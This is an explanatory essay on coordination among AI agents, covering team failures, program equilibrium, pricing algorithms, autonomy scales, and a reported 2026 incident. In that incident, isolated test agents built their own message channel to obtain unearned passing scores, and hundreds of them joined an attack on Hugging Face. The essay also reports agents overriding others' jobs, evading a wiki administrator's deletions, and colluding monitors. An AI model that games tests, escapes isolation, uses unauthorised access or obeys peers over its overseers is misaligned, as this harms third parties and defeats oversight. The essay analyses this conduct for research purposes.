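The coders at least had the same goal. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some failures arise only when agents serve different people and keep separate information. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together* with 77 scenarios in four settings, comparing one agent that served everybody with teams in which each person had their own agent. The results below are for teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages.

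| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

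The fourth setting was group orders and bookings in which one member had a special request, such as only a side dish. A single agent met the request about twice as often as a team did.

The teams failed for different reasons and needed different remedies. With the computing budget, many agents never acted. As teams of GPT-5.6 Sol grew from four to sixteen agents, the share that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. Adding a lead agent to the Claude teams helped at every size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people did better than the single agent. The GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without asking, and episodes in which this happened usually had a higher total score. The people who lost their jobs' computing time would presumably object, so the total score is an incomplete measure of how well such a team works.

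At the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded more often when their agents shared the calendar and patient notes but could not message each other (81.0%) than when they could (69.5%). When callers gave the facts bit by bit, some agent eventually had all the facts for 80% of the urgent patients whom the Opus 5 teams failed. The agents tended to book a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, along with some advice on following up, raised success from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent's rate.

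With group orders, the information usually went to the right agent but often arrived too late. In at least 94% of completed team runs, the agent that placed the order was sent the special request, but it had the request in its context when ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with different changes. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference. Opus 5 teams met the request in 47.4% of those reruns, compared with 45.5% when nothing changed. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%. Written rules against ordering early also helped, but agents kept overriding each other.

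### What to leave open

These results favour deciding in advance who is responsible for the whole outcome, and using software to ensure that an agent has read what it must before it does something it can't undo. They give less reason to fix the division of work in advance, because a team often discovers new subtasks as it goes.

Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, tested a way to keep the division of work open without letting it become chaotic. Their agents share a chart of subtasks and their dependencies. A worker can add a subtask it discovers, claim one that is ready, or mark its own as finished. Only the lead can take back stalled work, close a subtask that another agent left unfinished, or order a check. If two workers claim the same subtask, software resolves the conflict.

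Teams of five used this method for data analysis, debugging and extending a software library. They averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 70% for teams whose lead assigned everything and 74% for teams with no lead. Teams that had the same sort of chart but could not change it once work began used nearly twice as much text as those that could, by the researchers' normalised measure. Being able to revise the plan evidently helped a lot, even though the rules for revising it never changed.

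Agents may also develop a way of sharing plans that nobody designed. In *An Accidental Blackboard* (2026), Giles Edwards-Alexander of the software consultancy Thoughtworks describes four days in which ten engineers used many coding agents to build a system for handling airline disruptions. The engineers had told the agents to keep their plans in the shared code repository and update it constantly, to catch errors early. The agents began using the plans to coordinate: one would mark a line as in progress, and another would leave it alone until the work was done. But the constant updates overloaded the automated checks, so the engineers had the agents update the repository less often, and the agents could no longer follow each other's progress as it happened. Edwards-Alexander doubted that he could reliably get agents to coordinate this way again, and recommended giving them a separate channel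 built for coordination.

Roles can also stay fixed during a task and change between tasks. The agents in Hao, Wang and colleagues' *Evolve as a Team* (2026) discuss each practice task after finishing it. They can then add or remove roles, revise their notes on each other's strengths, and rewrite the team's shared rules, somewhat as the agents in Rehm's fishery rewrote their laws. After about 20 practice tasks for each benchmark or part of one, the researchers froze the roles and shared rules the agents had worked out and tested the team on new tasks. It did 6.6% better on average than the hand-designed team it had started from.

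## Commitment and predictability: what fixed rules make possible

When a team's roles stay fixed during a task, each agent can plan around what the others will do. People who can renegotiate everything may find this predictability hard to achieve. A commitment visibly binds someone to a course of action, so others can rely on it. A program that cannot change its rule may be better at this than a person who is free to change course.

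### The advantage of being unable to give way

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, two trucks carrying dynamite meet on a single-lane road, and one of them has to reverse. If both can reverse, each driver may wait for the other. But if one truck visibly has no reverse gear, the other driver backs up, and the truck with fewer options gets through first.

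In another example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so the buyer's claim that $16,000 is the limit is not very convincing. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000, and shows the seller the contract. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to the buyer. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept.

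The bet works only if the seller knows about it and nobody can cancel it. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A buyer could also send an agent with instructions that nobody can change in time. A program with a fixed rule is such an agent if the other side can see that its owner can't rewrite it during the negotiation. If the other side doesn't know the rule, the owner has given up flexibility for nothing.

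### Programs that read each other

The buyer's gain is the seller's loss, but a commitment can also benefit both sides. One case is the prisoner's dilemma played once, in which a bare promise to cooperate is not enough. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has the players submit programs instead of choosing actions. A computer lets each program read the other's text and then runs them both. Suppose both players submit this program:

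*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3 under the payoffs from the earlier example. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, and B gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. The same holds for A, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium where players choose programs instead of actions.

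The players must not be able to change their programs at the last moment. If A could wait until B's program had checked the text of A's program and then substitute one that always defects, A would get 5. Somebody also has to provide a computer that runs exactly the programs it has shown, and this changes the game, as the fine for defecting does.

Tennenholtz proved that, in any game, similar programs can sustain any combination of expected payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to minimise their payoff. In this prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium, so cooperation is possible but not guaranteed.

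Comparing texts is also brittle. If B adds a space or renames a variable, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, although they would have behaved identically. Two programmers who had the same idea independently would almost certainly write it differently, so they have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Separately trained agents had the same difficulty with the ten levers.

### Matching behaviour instead of text

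A more robust program looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this program FairBot, and contrasts reasoning about behaviour, as FairBot does, with comparing texts. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that will defect.

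It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each will cooperate only after proving that the other will. One might expect both searches to fail. In fact both programs cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let *P* be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If a proof of *P* exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true.
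3. The proof system can itself prove step 2, which says that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true.
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can prove the statement too. A proof of *P* therefore exists, and both programs find it.

A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version by Critch and colleagues that considers only proofs up to a certain length. Two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have also rebuilt the theory in Lean, which checks proofs by computer.

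A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. The difficulty is that two programs that simulate each other never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and does whatever the opponent does in the simulation. If ε is 0.05, the chain of simulations inside simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. It always ends with a program that cooperates outright, and every level above copies that choice, so two of these programs always cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets an average of

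0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2,

which is well below the 3 it could get by cooperating.

### Tests with language models

Reading another program is much harder in practice than comparing two texts. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes an open tournament in 2013 where programs received each other's code. The top three entries did not use that code and played at random.

Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each one would cooperate ten times in a row with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and about 84% of the time when the researchers had replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Current models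 would probably do better, but predicting a program's response to such a simple partner is easier than predicting its response to oneself.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents running Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and after each match the agents could see the opponent's code and rewrite their own. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved to simple rules based on what the opponent had done, such as repeating its last move. The agents kept adapting to each other, but they did so between matches, when they rewrote their programs. Only about 10% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one.

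This is only weak evidence for cooperation through program equilibrium, because players in a repeated game may also cooperate to avoid being punished in the next round for defecting. Being able to read code also did not reliably favour honest programs. In a simulation in which successful types of agent spread, populations told to cooperate and populations told to deceive were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their payoff came to dominate.

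Glass wrote strategies in ordinary prose instead of code. After seeing another player's strategy, one player decides whether to share 60 units equally with that player or take them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the main tournament, reads both strategies and works out what the deciding player's strategy implies. Of nine strategies, the most successful was to share only with players who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. The ranking depends on which nine strategies were included, but conditional cooperation did well under a wide range of payoffs.

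Rules written in prose don't have to match exactly, because a language model can recognise the same rule in different words. But the winning rule is incomplete, because when two players each share only if the other would, sharing and taking are equally consistent with it. The judge chose sharing, though nothing in the text required it. A misreading can also greatly reduce a strategy's score. Under Glass's scoring, a strategy loses about five times as much when another player wrongly refuses to share with it as when it shares once unnecessarily.

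Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They consider this a potential danger for AI systems whose job is to check one another. If such systems cooperate by not reporting each other's misbehaviour, they harm the people who rely on the checks.

### Pricing rules that react to a rival

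Customers can lose in a similar way when sellers cooperate. Two competing shops would both earn more if both charged more, but each can gain by undercutting the other, which keeps prices down. A commitment to respond to price cuts can remove the gain from undercutting.

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large American online retailers over about a year and a half. Two retailers could change their prices within an hour, one updated them daily, and two updated them weekly. The two fastest retailers reacted to the weekly retailers' price changes. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

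An invented example shows how the fast retailers' speed could raise everyone's prices. Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing to supply. A shop that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 84 − 2*p* + *r* units, so its profit is *p*(84 − 2*p* + *r*). If it takes the rival's price as given, its most profitable price is (84 + *r*)/4.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
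|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose prices at the same time | 28.00 | 28.00 | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| B's software automatically gives the best reply to A's price | 30.00 | 28.50 | 1,575 | 1,624.50 |
| Both use the rule 21 + *r*/3 | 31.50 | 31.50 | 1,653.75 | 1,653.75 |
| B's software matches A's price | 42.00 | 42.00 | 1,764 | 1,764 |

When B's software replies automatically, A gains less by cutting its price, because B's price falls too. A therefore charges 30 instead of 28. B's best reply is 28.50, so B has the lower price and the higher profit, but customers pay more at both shops. In a letter to the UK's competition regulator, MacKay and Brown explain that the slower sellers may largely stop competing on price, without any agreement between them.

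The rule 21 + *r*/3 cuts a shop's price by one cent for every three cents the rival cuts, a ratio that MacKay and Brown use as an example in the letter. If B's software simply matches A's price, A will choose 42, which is what a cartel would charge. B could then earn more for a while by dropping to 31.50, so the high price lasts only if B leaves the software alone. Brown and MacKay argue that firms do leave it alone for a time, because they typically update their software less often than the software updates their prices. Between updates, the rule is a short-run commitment. (Reacting to a rival does not guarantee a stable result, as the $23 million textbook showed.)

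Brown and MacKay fitted a model to their data and used it to simulate what prices would have been without pricing technology. They estimate that the technology raised average prices at the five retailers by 5%, though differences in demand between the retailers could explain some of the gaps. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that in German local markets with two petrol stations, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This counts against the idea that one fast seller is enough. It is consistent with two sellers committing to rules that react to each other, but also with learned collusion.

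### Does this need adaptation?

In the best-known study of learned collusion, Calvano and colleagues (2020) used simple learners much like the pair at the workbench. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that two copies of the learning program, competing in a simulated market, learned by trial and error to punish a price cut with a much larger cut. The threat of a price war then kept prices high, although nobody had programmed either copy to collude.

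The shops in the table reach high prices without learning, so adaptation is not necessary for high prices. Learning removes the need for a person to choose the rule. This matters for United States law, which has mostly focused on explicit agreements between sellers. But once the program stops learning, its threat to retaliate is a fixed rule too.

Learning can also keep prices down. Quanta Magazine describes learners that guarantee "no swap regret", which means that, in hindsight, a seller using one could not have done better by replacing every use of one price with some other price. Hartline and two students showed in 2024 that if two such learners reach equilibrium in a model market, their prices are competitive.

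Collina, Arunachaleswaran, Roth and two colleagues then replaced one of the learners with a seller that draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution weighted towards very high prices. This seller never reacts to its rival, so it cannot threaten anyone. Its high prices lead the learner to raise its own, and the fixed seller profits by occasionally undercutting the learner. Both sellers end up with high and nearly equal profits, and neither would gain by switching to another method. Although customers pay the high prices either way, Hartline does not consider this collusion, because one of the sellers is doing nothing to bring it about.

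Language models can also divide up a market without talking. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms with memory chose how much of several goods to produce and came to specialise in different ones. Such divisions may be less stable outside the laboratory. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, because the threat of later retaliation does less to deter an impatient agent from undercutting now. Most of the research also concerns markets with two sellers, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that collusion is harder with more.

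### Strategies written as code for hundreds of agents

People can examine fixed rules before using them. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a short program. The programs played the games without calling the models again, which made it practical to study groups of up to 256.

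Willis and colleagues used three fairly small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The models generated 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and the players could see how many others had cooperated but not which ones.

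In the public goods game, each player starts a round with one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among all players. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. A contributor gets back only half of their own unit in a group of four and 1/32 of it in a group of 64, so the temptation to keep the unit is greater in the larger group. In the second game, at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. The third is about harvesting a shared resource without exhausting it.

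In all three games, groups did badly when too many members had selfish strategies, but how badly depended on the model. Groups made up entirely of selfish Gemini strategies still did fairly well in the public goods game, whereas groups with a majority of selfish GPT strategies came close to the worst possible result.

Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows how well the groups did after 2,000 rounds of imitation, on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

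| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish strategies. When groups were smaller, a few were likely to consist entirely of cooperative members, who did well enough for others to copy them. The simulation leaves out communication, reputation and any reason for choosing a model other than its earnings, so it is more useful as evidence of a risk than as a forecast.

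### What inspection can guarantee

Developers can read these programs, test them and reject the dangerous ones. Willis and colleagues tested every program on all 5,461 possible histories of a seven-round game with three opponents, but this test does not cover the games that the programs later played. A 20-round game with three opponents has about 370 billion possible histories, and larger groups have far more.

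A complete list of a program's responses does not show which histories the group will produce. Gemini's strategies for the shared resource did well in every mixed or uniform group of four. In groups of 64, even those made up entirely of strategies meant to serve the group reached only about 50%. Each program's code stayed the same, so inspecting programs one at a time could not have shown whether a large group of them was safe.

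MacKay and Brown make a similar point about prices. A regulator who sees the rule 21 + *r*/3 cannot tell from the rule alone whether it harms customers. In the example, two shops using it will charge 31.50, above the competitive price of 28. If demand were a little stronger, with 94.5 in place of 84 in the formula, 31.50 would be the competitive price. Inspection also protects people only if the inspected program is the one that runs.

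One program that Willis and colleagues print shows why it helps to run a program briefly as well as read it. According to its description, this program, the most typical selfish GPT strategy for the public goods game, cooperates in the middle of the game if most others have been cooperating steadily. In the code, it defects in the first round, and again for two rounds after any round in which fewer than half of the others cooperated. If fewer than half cooperate two rounds in a row, it defects for the rest of the game.

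If four copies play together, they all defect in the first round, so they all defect in the second. That makes two bad rounds in a row, and none of them ever cooperates. A careful reader could work this out from the code, but running four copies for a few rounds would show it immediately.

### When nobody can revise the commitment

The program's rule is based on the assumption that two bad rounds show that the others are unwilling to cooperate. This is false when the others are copies of the program, because each copy is only responding to the others. Each copy earns 1 unit per round for 20 rounds, a total of 20 units, when it could have earned 40. Four people who had started this badly could suggest starting again, but the programs have no way to send such a suggestion and no rule for acting on one.

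Schelling saw the same danger in bargaining. Suppose the buyer and seller of the house negotiate by letter, and a signed offer is binding even before the other side receives it. The buyer signs an offer of $16,000 while the seller signs a demand for $19,000. When the letters arrive, both are stuck, like two trucks without a reverse gear, because they are bound to prices that rule out a sale, even if any price in between would have suited both.

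One remedy is to let a commitment lapse after a set time, or to allow changes under conditions that both sides know in advance. This limits the damage when an assumption turns out to be wrong, but it weakens the commitment. If the buyer's bet expired after a month, a patient seller could turn down $16,000 and ask for $19,000 five weeks later.

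## How much autonomy automated systems could develop

Autonomy is the extent to which a system decides its own actions, methods or goals, and a system can have a lot of one kind of autonomy and hardly any of another. The programs that Willis and colleagues studied, for example, had no way to suggest starting again. Giving them one would have increased their autonomy, but someone else would still have chosen the game and set the payoffs.

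### Actions, methods, arrangements and goals

In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi separated autonomy over how to reach a goal from autonomy over the goal itself. A finer division is useful for groups. Suppose several agents manage the heating in an office building, one per floor, and the owner has told them to cut the bill.

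An agent that can turn down a radiator without asking has some autonomy over its actions. If it can also choose between turning down radiators, heating the building for fewer hours and finding a cheaper tariff, it has autonomy over its methods. Agents that share a boiler have autonomy over their coordination arrangement if they can decide who controls it and change that decision when it works badly. If they could decide that staff comfort mattered more than the bill, they would have autonomy over their goals.

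A system can have one kind of autonomy without the others. A thermostat acts all winter without anyone's approval but chooses neither its method nor its goal. An agent might devise its own plan but need approval for every step. Choosing a subgoal is also different from choosing a goal. An agent that decides to look for a cheaper tariff has given itself a new objective, but only as a means to its owner's goal.

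### What the scales measure

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Recent scales for AI agents mostly have five or six levels and end with one called full autonomy, but they measure different things.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate an agent's autonomy, the complexity of its goals, its generality and its effect on its surroundings on separate scales. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define each level by the user's role. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, look at how much of a program's behaviour a model controls.

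| Scale | What it measures | Highest level | What moves an agent up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | How much the agent can do without direction or oversight | It performs every task without either | It depends on people for fewer tasks, or only in unusual circumstances |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, goal complexity | How complicated a goal the agent can pursue | It also generates its own goals | It can handle more subgoals, and harder ones |
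| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The user can only watch, or switch the agent off | Its developers have it involve the user less |
| Mitchell and colleagues | How much of the program's flow the model controls | The model writes and runs new code | Its developers let the model decide more of what the program does |

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels of autonomy by giving one agent the same request at each level, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for searches and summaries. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the work. At level 3, the agent plans the work and consults the user on questions such as which literature to read more deeply. At level 4, it asks only for things like a password or a final approval, and at level 5 it asks for nothing.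 The model, its tools and its computer are the same throughout, so the designers' choices determine the level, not the agent's capability.

The scales can rate the same product differently. A programming agent that writes code, but runs it only after its user approves each run, resembles the top level in Mitchell and colleagues' table, although they reserve the name "fully autonomous" for agents that can write and run code beyond predefined constraints. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the same agent is at level 4 at most. If its developers removed the approval step, it would move up that scale and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, but not their scale of goal complexity, because it could pursue the same goals as before.

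Only the top level of the goal-complexity scale covers agents that choose their own goals. The lower levels measure how well an agent pursues a goal, so a system that invented its own goals but pursued them poorly would not clearly fit any level. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) uses a simpler three-level scale and reserves the highest level for AI that develops its own objectives. None of these scales has a level for agents that can change how they coordinate.

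Feng and colleagues also suggest finding an agent's level by having it first try a task alone. If it fails, it tries again with somebody available to approve or reject its actions, then with somebody it can consult, and so on until it succeeds. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) repeats their argument that tests should measure how much involvement an agent requests as well as its capability. However, the proposed test does not quite separate the two. An agent that stops because its developers require approval may need as much help as one that stops because it is stuck. Both would get the same level, although a developer could raise the first agent's level by deleting the line of code that requires approval.

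### How long a task an agent can complete

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating the complexity of an agent's goals from how long a person would take to do the tasks the agent can complete. The best-known measurements of this sort come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly involving software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half its attempts.

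*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

The 27 hours are a person's working time, not the time an agent runs unattended. A longer horizon means that an agent can do more with whatever autonomy it has. It does not measure autonomy over goals, because METR chooses the tasks and decides what counts as success. An agent that put its task aside for something it considered more worthwhile would fail.

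METR's tasks are also well defined and self-contained, whereas in a real job the task may be unclear and the goals may change along the way (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The November update included some tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth evaluating is closer to choosing a goal than fixing a bug is, but METR still set the assignment.

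Some critics think the time horizons overstate what agents can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares them with records of how AI companies use agents internally. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents completed about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help. That implies a horizon of a few hours on this kind of work rather than 27 hours. The difference matters to anyone deciding how much work to hand over, though in both cases people still chose the work.

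### An organisation that nobody planned

In the experiments described so far, agents coordinated through channels that somebody had provided, and an agent that needed a better channel usually had no way to get one. In July 2026, a large number of agents made their own channel. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

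OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending each to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and in five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were trying to get passing scores they had not earned, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information that might help.

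One agent asked for ideas about a task that it had found to be impossible, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent, which had less time left, passed on its notes, and the newcomer took over from it and became a key coordinator. The newcomer complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often handed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to the coordinator.

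The agents developed shared signals, including HOLD, STOP and VETO, and named "owners" for particular tasks. In one case, a team had agreed that only one member should write to a certain shared location. The file there disappeared and its owner stopped answering. Another member had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long an agent had waited in a similar case and announced a countdown, although no designer had supplied a deadline. It heard no veto and put the copy in place. When the owner came back, it thanked the other agent and left the job to that agent.

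The signals did not always work. One agent announced a risky step and invited vetoes, but allowed only about 40 seconds for them. Other agents ignored HOLD signals or overwrote each other's work, and some of these clashes became open conflicts.

New conventions appeared and spread just as unevenly. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent seems to have had the same idea independently, and others copied it. After an agent accidentally posted under somebody else's name, agents began to sign messages cryptographically. At least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. At least one agent appears to have trusted a signature without checking it.

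These agents had far more control over how they coordinated than the agents in Rehm's fishery. They created the channel, the roles and the rules, and revised them as they went. But they did not control how long they could keep running. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at once, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process stopped the runs, but they do not know why.

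The episode also shows a problem with grading agents one at a time. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another agent, so an agent that carried out a coordinator's assignments and reported back might get a fairly low autonomy level even though no person was directing any of the work.

Because the transcripts were so long, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and the investigators warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents in the transcripts coordinated. The message counts are more reliable than the descriptions of what the agents were thinking.

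### The German wiki

A less harmful case seems to have begun two months earlier. Gulf News' *Researchers say thousands of AI agents turned an obscure German wiki* reports on DSE Wiki, a website about 25 years old that had received roughly ten edits in the previous two decades. Automated accounts began filling it with pages on 11 May. By mid-June they were using it to leave each other answers to what appear to have been timed test questions about searching the web.

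The administrator thought the pages were spam and deleted about 100 a day, while the agents created about 400. When agents noticed that the deletions went in alphabetical order, some began their page names with "ZZZ". Nine times, the agents replaced the front page with their own list of links and the administrator restored it. New edits stopped on 22 June, after more than 15,000 had been made.

Four independent researchers who discovered the activity attributed it to OpenAI's internal experiments. About half of the accounts had names that seemed to refer to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service. Neither clue is conclusive, since anyone can choose such a name and many companies rent Microsoft's computers. When Gulf News reported the attribution, OpenAI was reviewing the findings and had not confirmed it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used unauthorised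 outside services to communicate, but has not named this one.

### Two readings of the July incident

One could see the organisation that formed in July as nothing more than a tool:

1. OpenAI gave each agent a goal, which was to pass its test.
2. Many agents concluded that they could not do so by the permitted route.
3. Agents with the same problem could find out more together than alone.
4. They therefore organised themselves as a means to the assigned goal, and no other motive is needed to explain what they did.

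The first three premises are well supported. The creators of the test estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by the intended method, and agents using the message board achieved several things that Wijk and colleagues doubt a single agent could have. The agents' stated reasons mostly fit these premises too. An AI classifier reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about how their work would be scored or access to the scoring system, while 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully. One agent proposed a kind of experiment that might ruin the task of any agent that tried it. When its own turn came, it decided the risk outweighed the benefit and withdrew.

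The trouble is with the claim that no other motive is needed. Many agents shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks. Some arranged for information to reach the others only after their own runs had ended, and one of these described what it was doing as altruistic. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents simply living off other agents' work. A second reading starts from this behaviour:

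1. Some agents helped others when it could not improve their own scores, and some risked or gave up their own tasks to do it.
2. An agent that cared only about its assigned task would not have done this.
3. These agents therefore had a disposition to help their peers.
4. Such a disposition is a goal of their own, beyond the one that OpenAI assigned.

There is good evidence for the first premise. One coordinator had some agents find others with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that would probably end their chances of success. Some of these volunteers did crash or cut short their own runs.

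The second premise is less secure, because many volunteers thought they had already ruined their chances. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent with nothing to lose gives up nothing by helping, but it also gains nothing, so it needs a reason to help other than its own score.

The agents may sometimes have acted out of obedience instead of concern for others. One agent promised to try one of these experiments but put it off for two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its word. The first agent had earlier told itself, "We should obey collective." Of the 100 agents in the sample, 25 had joined the attack at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. An agent trained to follow instructions may act on a message simply because it looks like an instruction.

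Even if the disposition was real, the agents may not have chosen it. A researcher at OpenAI told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The investigation did not cover whether this training explains the agents' behaviour. If it does, they were applying a learned policy in a setting nobody had intended it for, somewhat as the Hanabi agents used their private codes with strangers. Some agents did consider whether to help others. One reasoned that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair to agents with deadlines of their own, but also that its task included no instruction to help them and that the message board was risky.

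The refusals do not fit either reading particularly well, since they improved no agent's score and did not help the group. One agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another continued to use access it should not have had, but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it would have meant deceiving a real person, and the agent that suggested it complied. This restraint is probably another effect of training, and it was usually too weak to change much. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents considered alerting a person in only three to six transcripts, and none tried to.

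The assigned goal therefore explains most of what the agents did, and a readiness to help or obey peers explains much of the rest. That readiness goes beyond what the first reading allows, but it falls short of autonomy over goals, since none of the reported reasoning shows an agent abandoning the aim of passing the test for one that neither its task nor its peers had suggested. It still mattered in practice, because someone who expected each agent to stop cooperating as soon as it had nothing to gain would have underestimated what the group could do.

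### Whether to build more autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues published their case against full autonomy in February 2025. They work at Hugging Face, which the agents attacked the following year. They considered how greater autonomy would affect each of 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They argue that the more control people give an agent, the less they keep. Several risks grow as a result, because errors build on each other over many steps and an agent that writes its own code can get round limits its developers set. Greater autonomy can bring benefits, but they find no clear benefit in full autonomy. They conclude that developers should build only agents over which people keep some control.

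Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The example strongly supports relying on human judgement where a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible, but its support is much weaker for tasks such as an agent disputing a phone bill.

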